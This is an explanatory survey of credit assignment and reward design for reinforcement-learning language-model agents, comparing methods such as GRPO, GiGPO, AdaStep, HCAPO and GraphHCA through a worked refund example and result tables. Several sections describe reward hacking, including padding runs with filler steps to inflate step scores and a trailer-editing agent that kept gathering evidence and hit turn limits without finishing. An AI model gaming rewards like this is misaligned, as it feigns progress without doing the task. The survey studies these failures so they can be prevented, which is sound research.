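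*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares all of these options except single actions. The tasks are household chores, web shopping and database queries. The better side of each pair comes from GPT-4o's expert run, and the worse side from the agent. For segments, GPT-4o divides the expert run into subtasks, such as finding an object, and the agent writes an alternative of the same length. Each segment's value is estimated from five rollouts that start where the segment ends. Training starts with pairs of short segments that differ widely in value. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

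| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter agent | 7-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert only | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| Whole trajectories | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| Everything from one step onward | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| Both of these, plus segments | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Sharing the history made almost no difference by itself, probably because the pair still compares everything that follows. Adding segments raised scores by 3.5 to 4 points. Cutting the expert run into fixed pieces of three steps gave the larger agent a score of 66.3, so most of its gain didn't depend on GPT-4o finding meaningful subtasks. But the combined method also trains on more pairs. In a separate comparison, the larger agent's score fell by 2.5 points without the easy-to-hard schedule.

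Comparing segments suits behavior whose steps only make sense together. In the refund task, searching again helps only once the agent opens the right account, so a comparison of single actions could miss the value of that search.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) builds preferences between single actions. At each step of an expert run, the current agent proposes four actions. The method discards any that match the expert's and uses the most likely remaining one as the loser. It never executes that action, so training cannot trigger side effects such as a mistaken refund. The table shows success rates for a 9-billion-parameter agent in simulated retail customer service.

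| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 21.7% |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 20.9% |
| GRPO | 40.0% |
| DPO on single actions | 41.4% |

The whole-trajectory result varied by 11.8 points across three training runs, so one bad run may account for much of the gap. With smaller agents, whole-trajectory DPO was stable and trailed by only 6 to 7 points. The more useful finding may be that single-action DPO took 1.6 times as long per training step as imitation, while GRPO took 13.6 times as long.

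Chen and Yuille also train the agent to imitate the expert throughout training, which stops the good action from losing probability along with the bad one. Without this imitation, a 2-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on a tool-use test fell from 90.9% to 72.5%.

The method assumes that any action unlike the expert's is worse. For example, verifying a customer by phone number would count as worse if the expert used an email address. The method also trains only on situations from expert runs, although it inserts some corrected mistakes into the history. The agent therefore gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes, such as opening the wrong account.

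*What Broke & Why* (2026) finds its pairs in the agent's attempts instead. A checker marks every step as a pass or a fail. Each pair combines a passing action from one attempt with a failing action from another, where both attempts had the same goal and reached the same web page. This works well for web pages because a program can match them by address and content. Conversations rarely match exactly, so pairs would be much harder to find in them.

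### The same scores in GRPO

GRPO uses the trajectory scores directly, without pairs. The table compares the refund runs' advantages under the last score with those under the minimum and the mean from earlier sections. A ranks first only under the last score.

| Trajectory score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −0.98 | +1.37 | −0.39 |
| Mean | +0.49 | −1.39 | +0.90 |
| Last score | +1.22 | 0.00 | −1.22 |

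Some versions, such as the one in *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ instead of $G$, which makes it larger. For three runs, this shrinks every advantage by 18% without changing its sign.

Standardizing scores within a group removes much of the information about how strong a preference is. In a group containing only A and C, C gets an advantage of +1 and A gets −1 whether trajectories are scored by the mean or the sum, even though the gap between their scores is over a hundred times as large under one method as under the other. GRPO therefore needs a margin as much as DPO does, such as a rule that skips groups whose scores barely differ.

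A sum of step scores can also outweigh the outcome reward before standardization. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the agent assess its progress before each action. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to the run's reward, a negative one subtracts 0.1, and success adds 1. At full weight, a failed run with 20 positive assessments earns 2.0, while a five-step success earns at most 1.5. They reduce the assessments' weight to zero by the end of training, partly to keep them from distorting the final policy. Counting the assessments as reward, rather than using them only to guide actions, raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's success by 5.5 points on household chores and 0.8 points in a web shop.

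### Learning step rewards from preferences

All of these methods start from step scores or verdicts and end with a comparison. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do the reverse in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*. Their method, iStar, derives a reward for each step from preferences between whole trajectories, so nobody has to label steps.

In each round, the agent attempts a task several times, and an outcome check sorts the attempts into better and worse ones. A second language model, $\pi_\phi$, trains on the resulting pairs with whole-trajectory DPO, using the agent's latest policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, as the reference. The reward for a step is then

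$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an action that the agent takes with probability 0.2 scores +0.41 if the second model assigns it probability 0.3, and −0.69 if the second model assigns it probability 0.1.

Adding up these rewards gives the trajectory score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so iStar is a sum rule with learned step scores. The sum is harder to inflate with filler steps than most. The second model can make some actions more likely only by making others less likely, so the reward can't be positive on average over the actions the agent would ordinarily take. A particular filler step can still earn a positive reward if the second model overrates it.

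One pair isn't enough to tell which step mattered. Trained only on the preference for A over B, the second model would raise the rewards for both A's wrong lookup and its refund. Separating the two requires other pairs, in which wrong lookups appear mostly in failed runs and completed refunds only in successful ones. Liu and colleagues prove that the step rewards fit the Bradley-Terry formula, but the proof concerns their total and doesn't guarantee that each step's reward reflects its contribution when data are limited.

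The agent itself trains on a combination of two advantages:

$$A_t = A^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\, A^{\text{step}}_t$$

The first is the usual group advantage for the outcome, the second standardizes the step rewards across all steps in the group, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The next table shows success rates for 7-billion-parameter agents in a simulated web shop and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where some mistakes can't be undone. RLOO is similar to GRPO and compares each run with the average of the others. GiGPO also compares actions taken in identical situations.

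| Method | Web shop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

The lead over GiGPO in the web shop is within the variation between training runs, which was about 3 to 4 points. The Sokoban result is more convincing. The agent's runs also became shorter as success rose, whereas padding would have made them longer.

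The third test was open-ended social conversation, where a language model rates from 0 to 10 how well the agent achieved its private goal. In the hard scenarios, iStar raised the best GRPO-trained agent's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 with GPT-4o as its partner. Liu and colleagues report these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

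How the step rewards are used in training seems to matter. In the web shop, RLOO reached 76.6% without them and 81.3% when the team added them to the outcome reward before computing advantages. Computing separate advantages for the step and outcome rewards gave 89.1%. A version with rewards for single tokens instead of steps reached 82.0%. Each figure comes from one training run, so only the larger differences mean much.

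## Assigning credit to individual actions

Training has to turn a trajectory's score into changes to individual actions, however that score is produced. iStar learns a separate reward for each step, but GRPO by default gives every token the model wrote in a trajectory the same advantage. Suppose eight runs of the refund task reach the step where the agent has to find the customer's account. Four search by order number and open the right account, and three of these succeed. The other four search by name and open the wrong account. One of them, trajectory A, searches again and succeeds, while the other three give up.

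Half the runs succeed, so every success gets an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. The searches by order number average +0.5 and the searches by name average −0.5, so GRPO correctly favors searching by order number on average. But A's wrong search gets +1, and the good search in the run that failed later gets −1. Such errors cancel out only over many runs, and longer runs make each action's advantage noisier because more unrelated events affect the outcome.

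### When failed runs contain more tool calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* examines how uniform credit affects tool use over a long training run. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems with Python. Its accuracy on test problems rose to 39.0% by training step 200, then fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% scored by a model trained without tools. About 70% of its trajectories contained a tool call throughout training, but the share of calls that ran without an error averaged 69% over the first 200 steps and only 48% over the rest.

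The proposed explanation begins with a count of the tokens that make up tool calls. Let $m_i$ be the number of these tokens in trajectory $i$, and let $\bar m^+$ and $\bar m^-$ be their average number per turn in correct and incorrect trajectories. The training program weights each trajectory by its number of turns when it computes the mean reward. The advantages on all the tool tokens in a group then add up to

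$$\sum_i m_i A_i = M\sigma\,(\bar m^+ - \bar m^-)$$

where $M$ is the total number of turns and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The total is negative whenever incorrect trajectories contain more tool tokens per turn, even if most trajectories are correct.

| | Correct trajectory | Incorrect trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 2 | 4 |
| Tool tokens | 20 | 80 |
| Advantage | +1.41 | −0.71 |
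| Total credit on tool tokens | +28.3 | −56.6 |

Two of the six turns belong to the correct trajectory, so the mean reward is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.47. The tool tokens' advantages sum to about −28. Ordinary GRPO, which counts trajectories instead of turns, would give advantages of +1 and −1, for a sum of −60, so weighting by turns doesn't cause the problem.

Averaging the training objective over tokens can worsen credit assignment because it gives long trajectories more weight. Suppose the correct trajectory has 100 tokens and the incorrect one has 800. Their tool credit per token written is +0.283 and −0.071, respectively. Weighting the two trajectories equally gives an average of +0.106, but averaging over all 900 tokens gives −0.031. In the long training run, token averaging turned positive tool credit negative in 368 of 500 batches (73.6%).

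Retries get even more blame. At the end of training, the agent called a tool again on the next turn 89% of the time if its first call had failed, and 12% of the time if it had succeeded. In all four models tested on mathematics, retries were more common in runs that ended with a wrong answer. In those runs, a successful retry gets the same negative advantage as the failed call it repaired.

The batch counts come from a single training run, and causation could partly run the other way, since an agent whose calls fail more often will also retry more often. A better test is whether removing the negative total helps. When a group's total is negative, the paper's method, transition-aware credit assignment (TACA), brings it to zero by adding the same amount to the advantage of every tool token in the group. In the example, adding 0.28 per token changes the advantages to +1.70 and −0.42 and preserves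 the gap between them.

TACA also compares the average reward of runs that used a tool with that of runs that answered directly, and shifts credit at the point where the agent chose whether to use a tool. In addition, it keeps training the model to reproduce tool calls from earlier correct runs.

| Model and task | GRPO weighted by turns | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, six mathematics tests | 28.6 | 33.2 |
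| Qwen2.5-3B, six mathematics tests | 39.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six mathematics tests | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, six mathematics tests | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming | 42.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, web shop | 56.8 | 67.2 |

Removing the credit correction lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 33.2 to 30.3. Removing either of the other parts lowered it by about as much, so the correction accounts for only part of the gain. More than half of the programming gain comes from one of the four sources of problems, where the score doubled from 25 to 50.

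The correction also favors tools even where they don't help, because it raises the credit for calling a tool but not for answering directly. Comparing runs that call a tool with runs that answer directly can offset this, but only in groups that contain both.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Telling a good tool call from a bad one in the same trajectory requires comparing each with what else the agent could have done at that point. GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), which Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with runs already collected. It finds states that several runs of a task reached, such as the same web page, and compares what followed.

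If a run ends at step $T$ with reward $R$, the return from step $t$ is $G_t = \gamma^{T-t}R$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so quicker successes earn more. GiGPO adds a local advantage to the usual one for the whole trajectory:

$$A_t = A^{\text{traj}} + \omega\,\frac{G_t - \text{mean}(G \text{ from this state})}{\text{std}(G \text{ from this state})}$$

The weight $\omega$ is the same everywhere. In the example, four runs reach the wrong customer's account and only A recovers. Ignoring the discount, their returns are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so A's second search gets a local advantage of +1.73 and giving up gets −0.58. The baseline already reflects the earlier mistake, so the agent gets full credit for the repair.

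A's wrong search is harder to judge. GiGPO compares it with the other seven searches made from the same starting point, but scores it by A's own return of 1. The wrong search therefore gets a local advantage of +1 on top of the trajectory's +1. Searches by name average −0.5, as they do under GRPO.

On ALFWorld, the household game, GiGPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 72.8% to 86.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 77.6% to 90.8% with a 7-billion-parameter one. In the simulated web shop, it raised the rate from 56.8% to 67.4% with the smaller model and from 66.1% to 75.2% with the larger. But when Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in *AdaStep*, GiGPO and GRPO both reached 71.1% on ALFWorld. GiGPO was still far ahead in the web shop, at 64.6% against 38.8%.

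GiGPO depends on exact matches between states, which are rare in customer conversations. When only one run visits a state, GiGPO has nothing to compare. States that look the same can also differ in substance. For example, an account page that doesn't list pending refunds looks identical before and after the agent issues a refund, but issuing that refund again would be a serious mistake.

### How much to trust a local comparison

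Wang and colleagues give an example of how misleading a single comparison can be. In two web shop runs, the agent had to buy meat snacks in a particular flavor and clicked the right flavor on the same product page. It finished one run in 8 steps, but in the other it went off to browse and took 23. GiGPO gave the same correct click an advantage of 3.33 in the shorter run and −1.51 in the longer one.

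Their method, AdaStep, gives each state its own weight in place of $\omega$. The weight is the share of the variation in returns that comes from the choice of action, rather than from what happens afterward:

$$w(s) = \frac{\text{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\text{Var}(G \mid s)} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_a[\text{Var}(G \mid s,a)]}{\text{Var}(G \mid s)}$$

Of all single multipliers for that state, this one brings the noisy local estimates closest to the true advantages on average. When luck explains most of the variation in returns, $w$ is near 0 and the trajectory's own advantage largely determines the credit. The returns of the eight searches have a variance of 0.25, and the variance among searches of the same kind is 0.1875, so $w$ is only 0.25, even though one kind of search succeeds three times as often as the other. In the web shop example, AdaStep changed the two advantages to 1.07 and 0.35.

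Shrinking also weakens the true signal. Averaging the returns of all the runs that took the same action would instead give every search by order number a local advantage of +0.25 before standardization, including the search in the failed run. AdaStep keeps each run's own return, so that search still gets −0.125. Wang and colleagues didn't include averaging in their training experiments.

AdaStep can estimate $w$ only for states where runs took at least two different actions, each at least twice. For all other states, it uses a weight of 1. This default gives full weight to the weakest evidence, which is odd for a cautious method, but it worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ALFWorld success was 97.6% with this default and 92.2% with a default of 0.

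AdaStep beat GiGPO on every benchmark with all three models that Wang and colleagues trained. With the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models, it gained about 5 points on ALFWorld and 2 to 5 points in the web shop. On ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, it gained 9.4 points with the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.5 with the largest.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) decides how much to trust local credit in a different way. Its method, GACA, mixes the two advantages:

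$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^{\text{traj}} + \lambda_t\,A^{\text{local}}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1)$$

Here $c_t$ measures how surprising the agent's response was, meaning how unlikely it was under the agent's own probabilities. It is the response's average negative log-probability per token, divided by the average for the trajectory. The rationale is that surprising responses tend to come when the agent had real alternatives, which makes a local comparison more informative. A small check supports this. The team sampled new responses at pairs of moments from the same run, and two samples led to different actions 18% of the time at the moment with the more surprising original response, compared with 10% at the other. But surprise is only a proxy for having real alternatives, because an agent can also word a routine message in an unusual way.

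The best evidence for GACA comes from its controls on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Credit | Success |
|---|---|
| Trajectory advantage only | 85.9% |
| Local advantage only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
| GACA with its weights shuffled within each run | 88.5% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

Most of the improvement over the trajectory advantage comes from combining the two signals at all. The 96.9% success rate is the best of about 60 evaluations of one training run, all on the same 128 tasks. Halfway through training, at update 150, success was 92.2%. The controls went through the same selection, so comparisons within this experiment are fairer than comparisons with other papers.

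### Credit in hindsight

Another approach begins at the end of the run and asks whether success makes an earlier action look more likely. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as hindsight credit assignment. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

In the example, half of all runs search by order number, but three quarters of the successful ones do. The ratio of the second share to the first is 1.5, which is also the success rate after that search (75%) divided by the overall success rate (50%). For searching by name, the ratio is 0.5.

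*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the left-hand side with the agent's own model. Its method, HCAPO, puts the successful outcome into the prompt and computes how probable each action would have been with that knowledge. This takes only about 8% of training time because the model generates no new text. HCAPO then multiplies the discounted outcome by the resulting ratio, standardizes the product and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

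In its estimate, HCAPO divides by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the run, whereas the left-hand side of the formula requires dividing by the action's ordinary probability. An action that is always predictable, such as a routine greeting, can therefore get a high ratio without contributing to success. HCAPO also can't use the ratio to distinguish between actions in a failed run, because it multiplies the ratio by a reward of 0.

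At 7 billion parameters, HCAPO had a success rate of 91.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 73.8% in the web shop, compared with 66.1%. Runs in the web shop also shortened from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. GiGPO's published figures are 90.8% and 72.8%, so HCAPO and GiGPO perform about equally well. On seven sets of search questions, Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3% for HCAPO and 47.2% for GiGPO, but HCAPO's seven scores average 47.3%, only 0.1 points above GiGPO.

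Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, use the right-hand side of the formula instead. If an action always leads to the same next state, the ratio is the chance of success from the next state $s'$ divided by the chance from the current one. Its logarithm is the step's credit:

$$\ell = \log \Phi(s') - \log \Phi(s)$$

To estimate $\Phi$, GraphHCA merges all the runs of a task into one graph in which identical states share a node. Success has the value 1 and failure 0. Every other state gets 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often the agent went to each, so detours lower the value.

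Without that factor, the right account has a value of 0.8, because five runs reached it, including A, and four of them succeeded. The wrong account has a value of 0.2, because one run in four got from there to the right account (0.25 × 0.8). The starting point has a value of 0.5. Searching by name therefore gets a credit of $\log(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$ even in A, which succeeded, and searching by order number gets +0.47 even in the run that failed later. A's repair gets +1.39.

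GraphHCA standardizes these credits among the actions taken from the same state and adds the trajectory advantage. The table gives the final credit for three actions in the example. For GiGPO and GraphHCA, the two parts have equal weight.

| Action | GRPO | GiGPO | AdaStep | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good search in the run that later failed | −1 | −2 | −1.25 | 0 |
| A's wrong search | +1 | +2 | +1.25 | 0 |
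| A's repair | +1 | +2.73 | +2.73 | +2.73 |

Only GraphHCA rewards A's repair without also rewarding the mistake before it, because it evaluates a search by the outcomes of all the runs that reached the same page, not just the outcome of that run.

This relies on the average being a fair guide to a state's value. When Zhu and colleagues instead rated each state by its best continuation, as an earlier shortest-path method in effect does, ALFWorld success with a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. Their method also inherits GiGPO's need for matching states and assumes that actions have predictable results, which may not be true of live services.

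The next table puts success rates for Qwen2.5 models side by side. GRPO and GiGPO appear twice because their published figures differ.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | Web shop, 1.5B | Web shop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, as quoted for GACA | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GRPO, as reported by Zhu and colleagues | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| GiGPO, as quoted for GACA | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
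| GiGPO, as reported by Zhu and colleagues | 89.5 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

The two GRPO figures for the larger model in the web shop differ by 9.3 points, more than HCAPO's whole gain there, so small differences between methods from different papers mean little. The advantage of step-level credit over GRPO on ALFWorld is much more reliable, since it is at least 13 points in every comparison in the table. But ALFWorld has little room left to separate the best methods. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2, a large recent model, solved 96.4% of the tasks with prompting alone.

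### Shaping rewards without changing the best policy

GraphHCA's credit for a step is a difference between two values, and such differences have a useful property that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. In potential-based shaping, the designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the agent's situation, called a potential, and adds its change to each step's reward:

$$r_t' = r_t + \Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$$

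As with progress scores, everything in the middle cancels over a whole trajectory (a telescoping sum):

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t' = R(\tau) + \Phi(h_{T+1}) - \Phi(h_1)$$

If the potential is 0 whenever a run ends, the total is $R(\tau) - \Phi(h_1)$. All runs of a task start from the same $\Phi(h_1)$, so shaping lowers every policy's expected reward by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. With a discount $\gamma$, the added term becomes $\gamma\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$ and the result is the same.

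Raw step scores don't cancel, so they have no such guarantee. The next table adds both kinds of step reward to the outcome for the original three refund runs, with a starting potential of 0.70.

| Run | Outcome only | Outcome plus step scores | Outcome plus shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refund issued | 1 | 4.8 | 0.30 |
| B: handed over unfinished | 0 | 1.8 | −0.70 |
| C: padded, no refund | 0 | 7.95 | −0.70 |

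Raw scores put C first even though only A completed the task. With shaping, A leads both others by exactly 1, the same margin as on outcome alone. Because the changes cancel, an agent also can't gain reward by going in circles. SeekJudge's per-step variant adds a raw score to each step's reward, and PURE replaces the outcome with the worst score, so the theorem doesn't apply to either method.

The theorem holds even if the potential comes from a poor judge. A poor judge would slow learning without changing which behavior is best. But the potential has to be 0 at every ending, including when the agent gives up or runs out of turns. If the final potential were the judge's last score instead, an agent could raise its reward by ending in a situation that the judge overrates.

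The theorem also doesn't guarantee better credit assignment. If GRPO scores whole runs by their shaped totals, shaping has no effect, because it shifts every total in the group by the same constant and subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping makes a difference only when each action gets its own return. The shaped return from step $t$ onward is $R(\tau) - \Phi(h_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline for each situation. With the values from the earlier table of step-score meanings, A's wrong lookup gets $1 - 0.72 = +0.28$, which is still positive because the run succeeded. Counting only the immediate change in potential would give −0.07, which has the right sign, but this method relies entirely on the judge's values and can miss harm that appears later.

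GraphHCA rescales its credits separately in each state, so the exact guarantee doesn't hold for the final credits, but the order of the actions within each state is preserved.

### Redistributing the final reward

Training can divide the final reward among the steps instead of adding to it. The approach goes back to *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019), which predates language-model agents. A neural network predicts the final return after each step, and the step's reward is the change in that prediction. For A, these rewards are the progress scores from the earlier table, except that the first step also gets the initial 0.70. The rewards arrive earlier but still add up to the original 1, so redistribution also leaves the best policy unchanged.

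*AttnSR* (2026) avoids training a predictor by using the policy's own attention, the weights that show how strongly a language model draws on each earlier piece of text. Starting from the final step, it traces which earlier steps that step attended to, which steps those attended to, and so on back to the start. It corrects for the tendency to favor recent steps and divides a small budget among the earlier steps according to their relevance:

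$$B = 0.25\, C\,(R - \bar R)$$

$C$ is a confidence between 0 and 1, which is higher when the attention is concentrated and consistent across the model's layers. $\bar R$ is a running average of past rewards. With a confidence of 0.5 and an average of 0.6, the amount to share out is +0.05 after a success and −0.075 after a failure. The agent still receives the full outcome reward at the end.

Adding $B$ to the outcome reward changes the total, and the paper acknowledges that this might also change the best policy. The budget can't exceed 0.25 however long the run is, so padding the run can't add much reward. The more basic weakness is that attention measures how relevant a step is rather than how good it is. All the early steps in a successful run get rewards of the same sign, so if A's later steps drew heavily on the wrong lookup to correct it, that lookup would earn a larger reward.

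The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate values. On ALFWorld, *AttnSR* raised success from 91.2% to 97.1%, or from 24 failures to 8 in 274 tasks. A control that ignored attention and gave later steps larger rewards reached 92.3%, so how rewards are allocated seems to matter. In the web shop, success rose by only 0.8 points and the score for partial success fell by a point. On ScienceWorld, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9% and the agent took 30% fewer steps. Only the ALFWorld gain remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

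### Whether finer credit is necessary

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) argues that GRPO already assigns some credit to individual steps. When several runs begin with the same tokens, those tokens receive the advantages of all the runs that share them. In the example, the shared search by order number gets +1 three times and −1 once, for a total of +2. This total reflects how well runs turned out after that search, much as a Monte Carlo step label would, and computing it doesn't require training a judge.

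They also identify a flaw in this hidden process reward. A beginning that many runs share has more influence on training than one that few share, so they divide each beginning's weight by the number of runs that share it. In their reasoning experiments, models trained this way reached higher accuracy than models trained with standard GRPO, and did so faster.

The argument is correct, but it is weaker for long agent runs because the overlap has to be exact, token by token, and two agents seldom write the same reasoning before making the same call. Once runs diverge, GRPO makes no further comparison between them, even if they later return to the same page. GiGPO and GraphHCA can use that shared page to compare them again.

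*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, makes the theoretical case for outcome supervision. It proves that if the data adequately cover the situations a good policy would meet at each step, the extra data needed to learn from outcomes alone, rather than from step rewards, grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. This is far slower than the exponential growth in the number of possible trajectories, which reaches $10^{50}$ with 10 possible actions at each of 50 steps.

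A polynomial factor can still be large, since 50 squared is 2,500. The theorem is also about how much data an ideal learner would need, and GRPO with eight runs per task is far from ideal. The theorem rules out the claim that long tasks make outcome supervision hopeless, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of supervision need about the same amount of data in practice.

The same paper shows that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward. The reason resembles the telescoping sum. If a policy $\pi$ collects the advantages of some other policy $\mu$ as rewards, its expected total is

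$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\mu(h_t, a_t)\right] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected outcome reward. Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, the policy that collects the most advantage is also the one that succeeds most often. Adding up values instead of advantages has no such property, because every extra step would add to the total.

These results weaken the case for having people or large models label steps, but not for reusing runs that training has already collected. GraphHCA's calculations take 0.06% of a training step's time, and GACA's take 0.09 seconds out of about 372. On ALFWorld and in the web shop, Zhu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter agent reached GRPO's final success rate in about a third of the training steps. They stopped training after 150 steps, so part of GRPO's deficit may be slower learning that a longer run would make up.

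## Combining step judgments with outcome checks

Outcome checks are harder to fool than step judges but give much less information about individual steps. Most training setups for agents therefore use both. Even a little outcome checking can help. In PURE, for example, training lasted longer before collapsing when a tenth of the problems had verified answers. The designer still has to decide how much weight to give each signal, and when.

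### Four formulas

Let $O$ be the outcome reward (1 or 0), $P$ the mean step score, $F$ the number of steps that the judge flags as faults, and $\lambda$ a weight. The table shows four schemes applied to the refund runs, with $\lambda = 0.5$ when it weights $P$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ when it weights $F$. Any step scored below 0.5 counts as a fault.

| Scheme | Reward | A: refund issued | B: handed over unfinished | C: padded, no refund |
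|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | $O + \lambda P$ | 1.38 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Decaying weight, once it reaches zero | $O + \lambda_u P,\; \lambda_u \to 0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | $O + \lambda\, O P$ | 1.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalties only | $O - \lambda F$ | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |

The subscript $u$ counts training updates. With a gate, step scores add to the reward only if the run succeeds. With penalties only, step scores can lower the reward but never raise it.

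All four schemes rank A first. A fixed weight guarantees this for any $\lambda$ below 1, because a mean step score can't exceed 1. The guarantee doesn't hold if $P$ is a sum, which padding can inflate.

The schemes differ more in how they treat padding. If A made ten more harmless lookups, each scored 0.85, its mean step score would rise from 0.76 to 0.82. Both the fixed weight and the gate would then raise its reward to 1.41, while penalties alone would leave the reward unchanged. The gate prevents the agent from gaining reward by padding a failed trajectory, but the agent can still gain reward by padding a successful one.

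### Fixed and decaying weights in video editing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The work comes in four task types:

- content selection, or choosing which shots to use
- narrative sequencing, or putting shuffled shots in order
- rough cut, or deciding where each shot starts and ends
- fine cut, or adding dialogue, music and transitions and rendering the result

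The agent has a command line and eight tools for inspecting pictures and sound, and it can take up to 100 turns. It trained for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films. The team tested it on 81 tasks from six other films, running each task four times.

Different models supplied the two rewards. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn −1, 0 or +1, and the team averaged three votes per turn. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the finished rough and fine cuts, with some automatic checks for the rough cuts. Automatic checks alone scored the other two task types.

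For turn $t$ of run $i$, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \text{mean}_t}{\text{std}_t}$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the turn's score, and the mean and standard deviation cover the same turn number in the other attempts at the task as well. One version kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 throughout. Another kept it there until update 20 and then lowered it to zero by update 30:

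$$\lambda_u = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3 \qquad \text{for } 20 < u < 30$$

The cubic curve falls quickly, so the weight is already 0.0625 at update 25. The table compares both versions with training on outcomes alone.

| Task type | Turns per run, outcome only | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Decaying weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content selection | 34.8 | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
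| Narrative sequencing | 32.3 | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough cut | 37.7 | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine cut | 65.4 | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 45.1 | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising through training while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent's final content selection score was 0.482, which is lower than the untrained model's and about what it would have gotten by selecting every available shot (0.478).

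The agent's behavior explains most of this.

| | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Decaying weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per run | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per run | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Characters of reasoning per turn | 618 | 761 | 1,035 |
| Runs cut off by a limit | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

The agent with the fixed weight kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns or context before delivering anything. It took 85 turns on average to put a few shots in order, while the untrained model took 15. Long reasoning wasn't harmful in itself, though. The agent with the decaying weight nearly always finished, and it reasoned almost as much per run. Multiplying turns by reasoning per turn gives roughly 59,000 characters for that agent and 63,000 for the one with the fixed weight.

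The scoring rules may explain why finishing became rare. The judge gives +1 for new, relevant information but 0 for routine file operations, which can include saving the answer. Suppose that at turn 30, four of eight runs inspect something new and four save their answers. The process term then adds 0.47 to the advantage of inspecting and subtracts 0.47 from that of saving. Standardizing by turn number keeps extra turns from earning credit on average, but it can't correct a judge that undervalues the step that ends the task.

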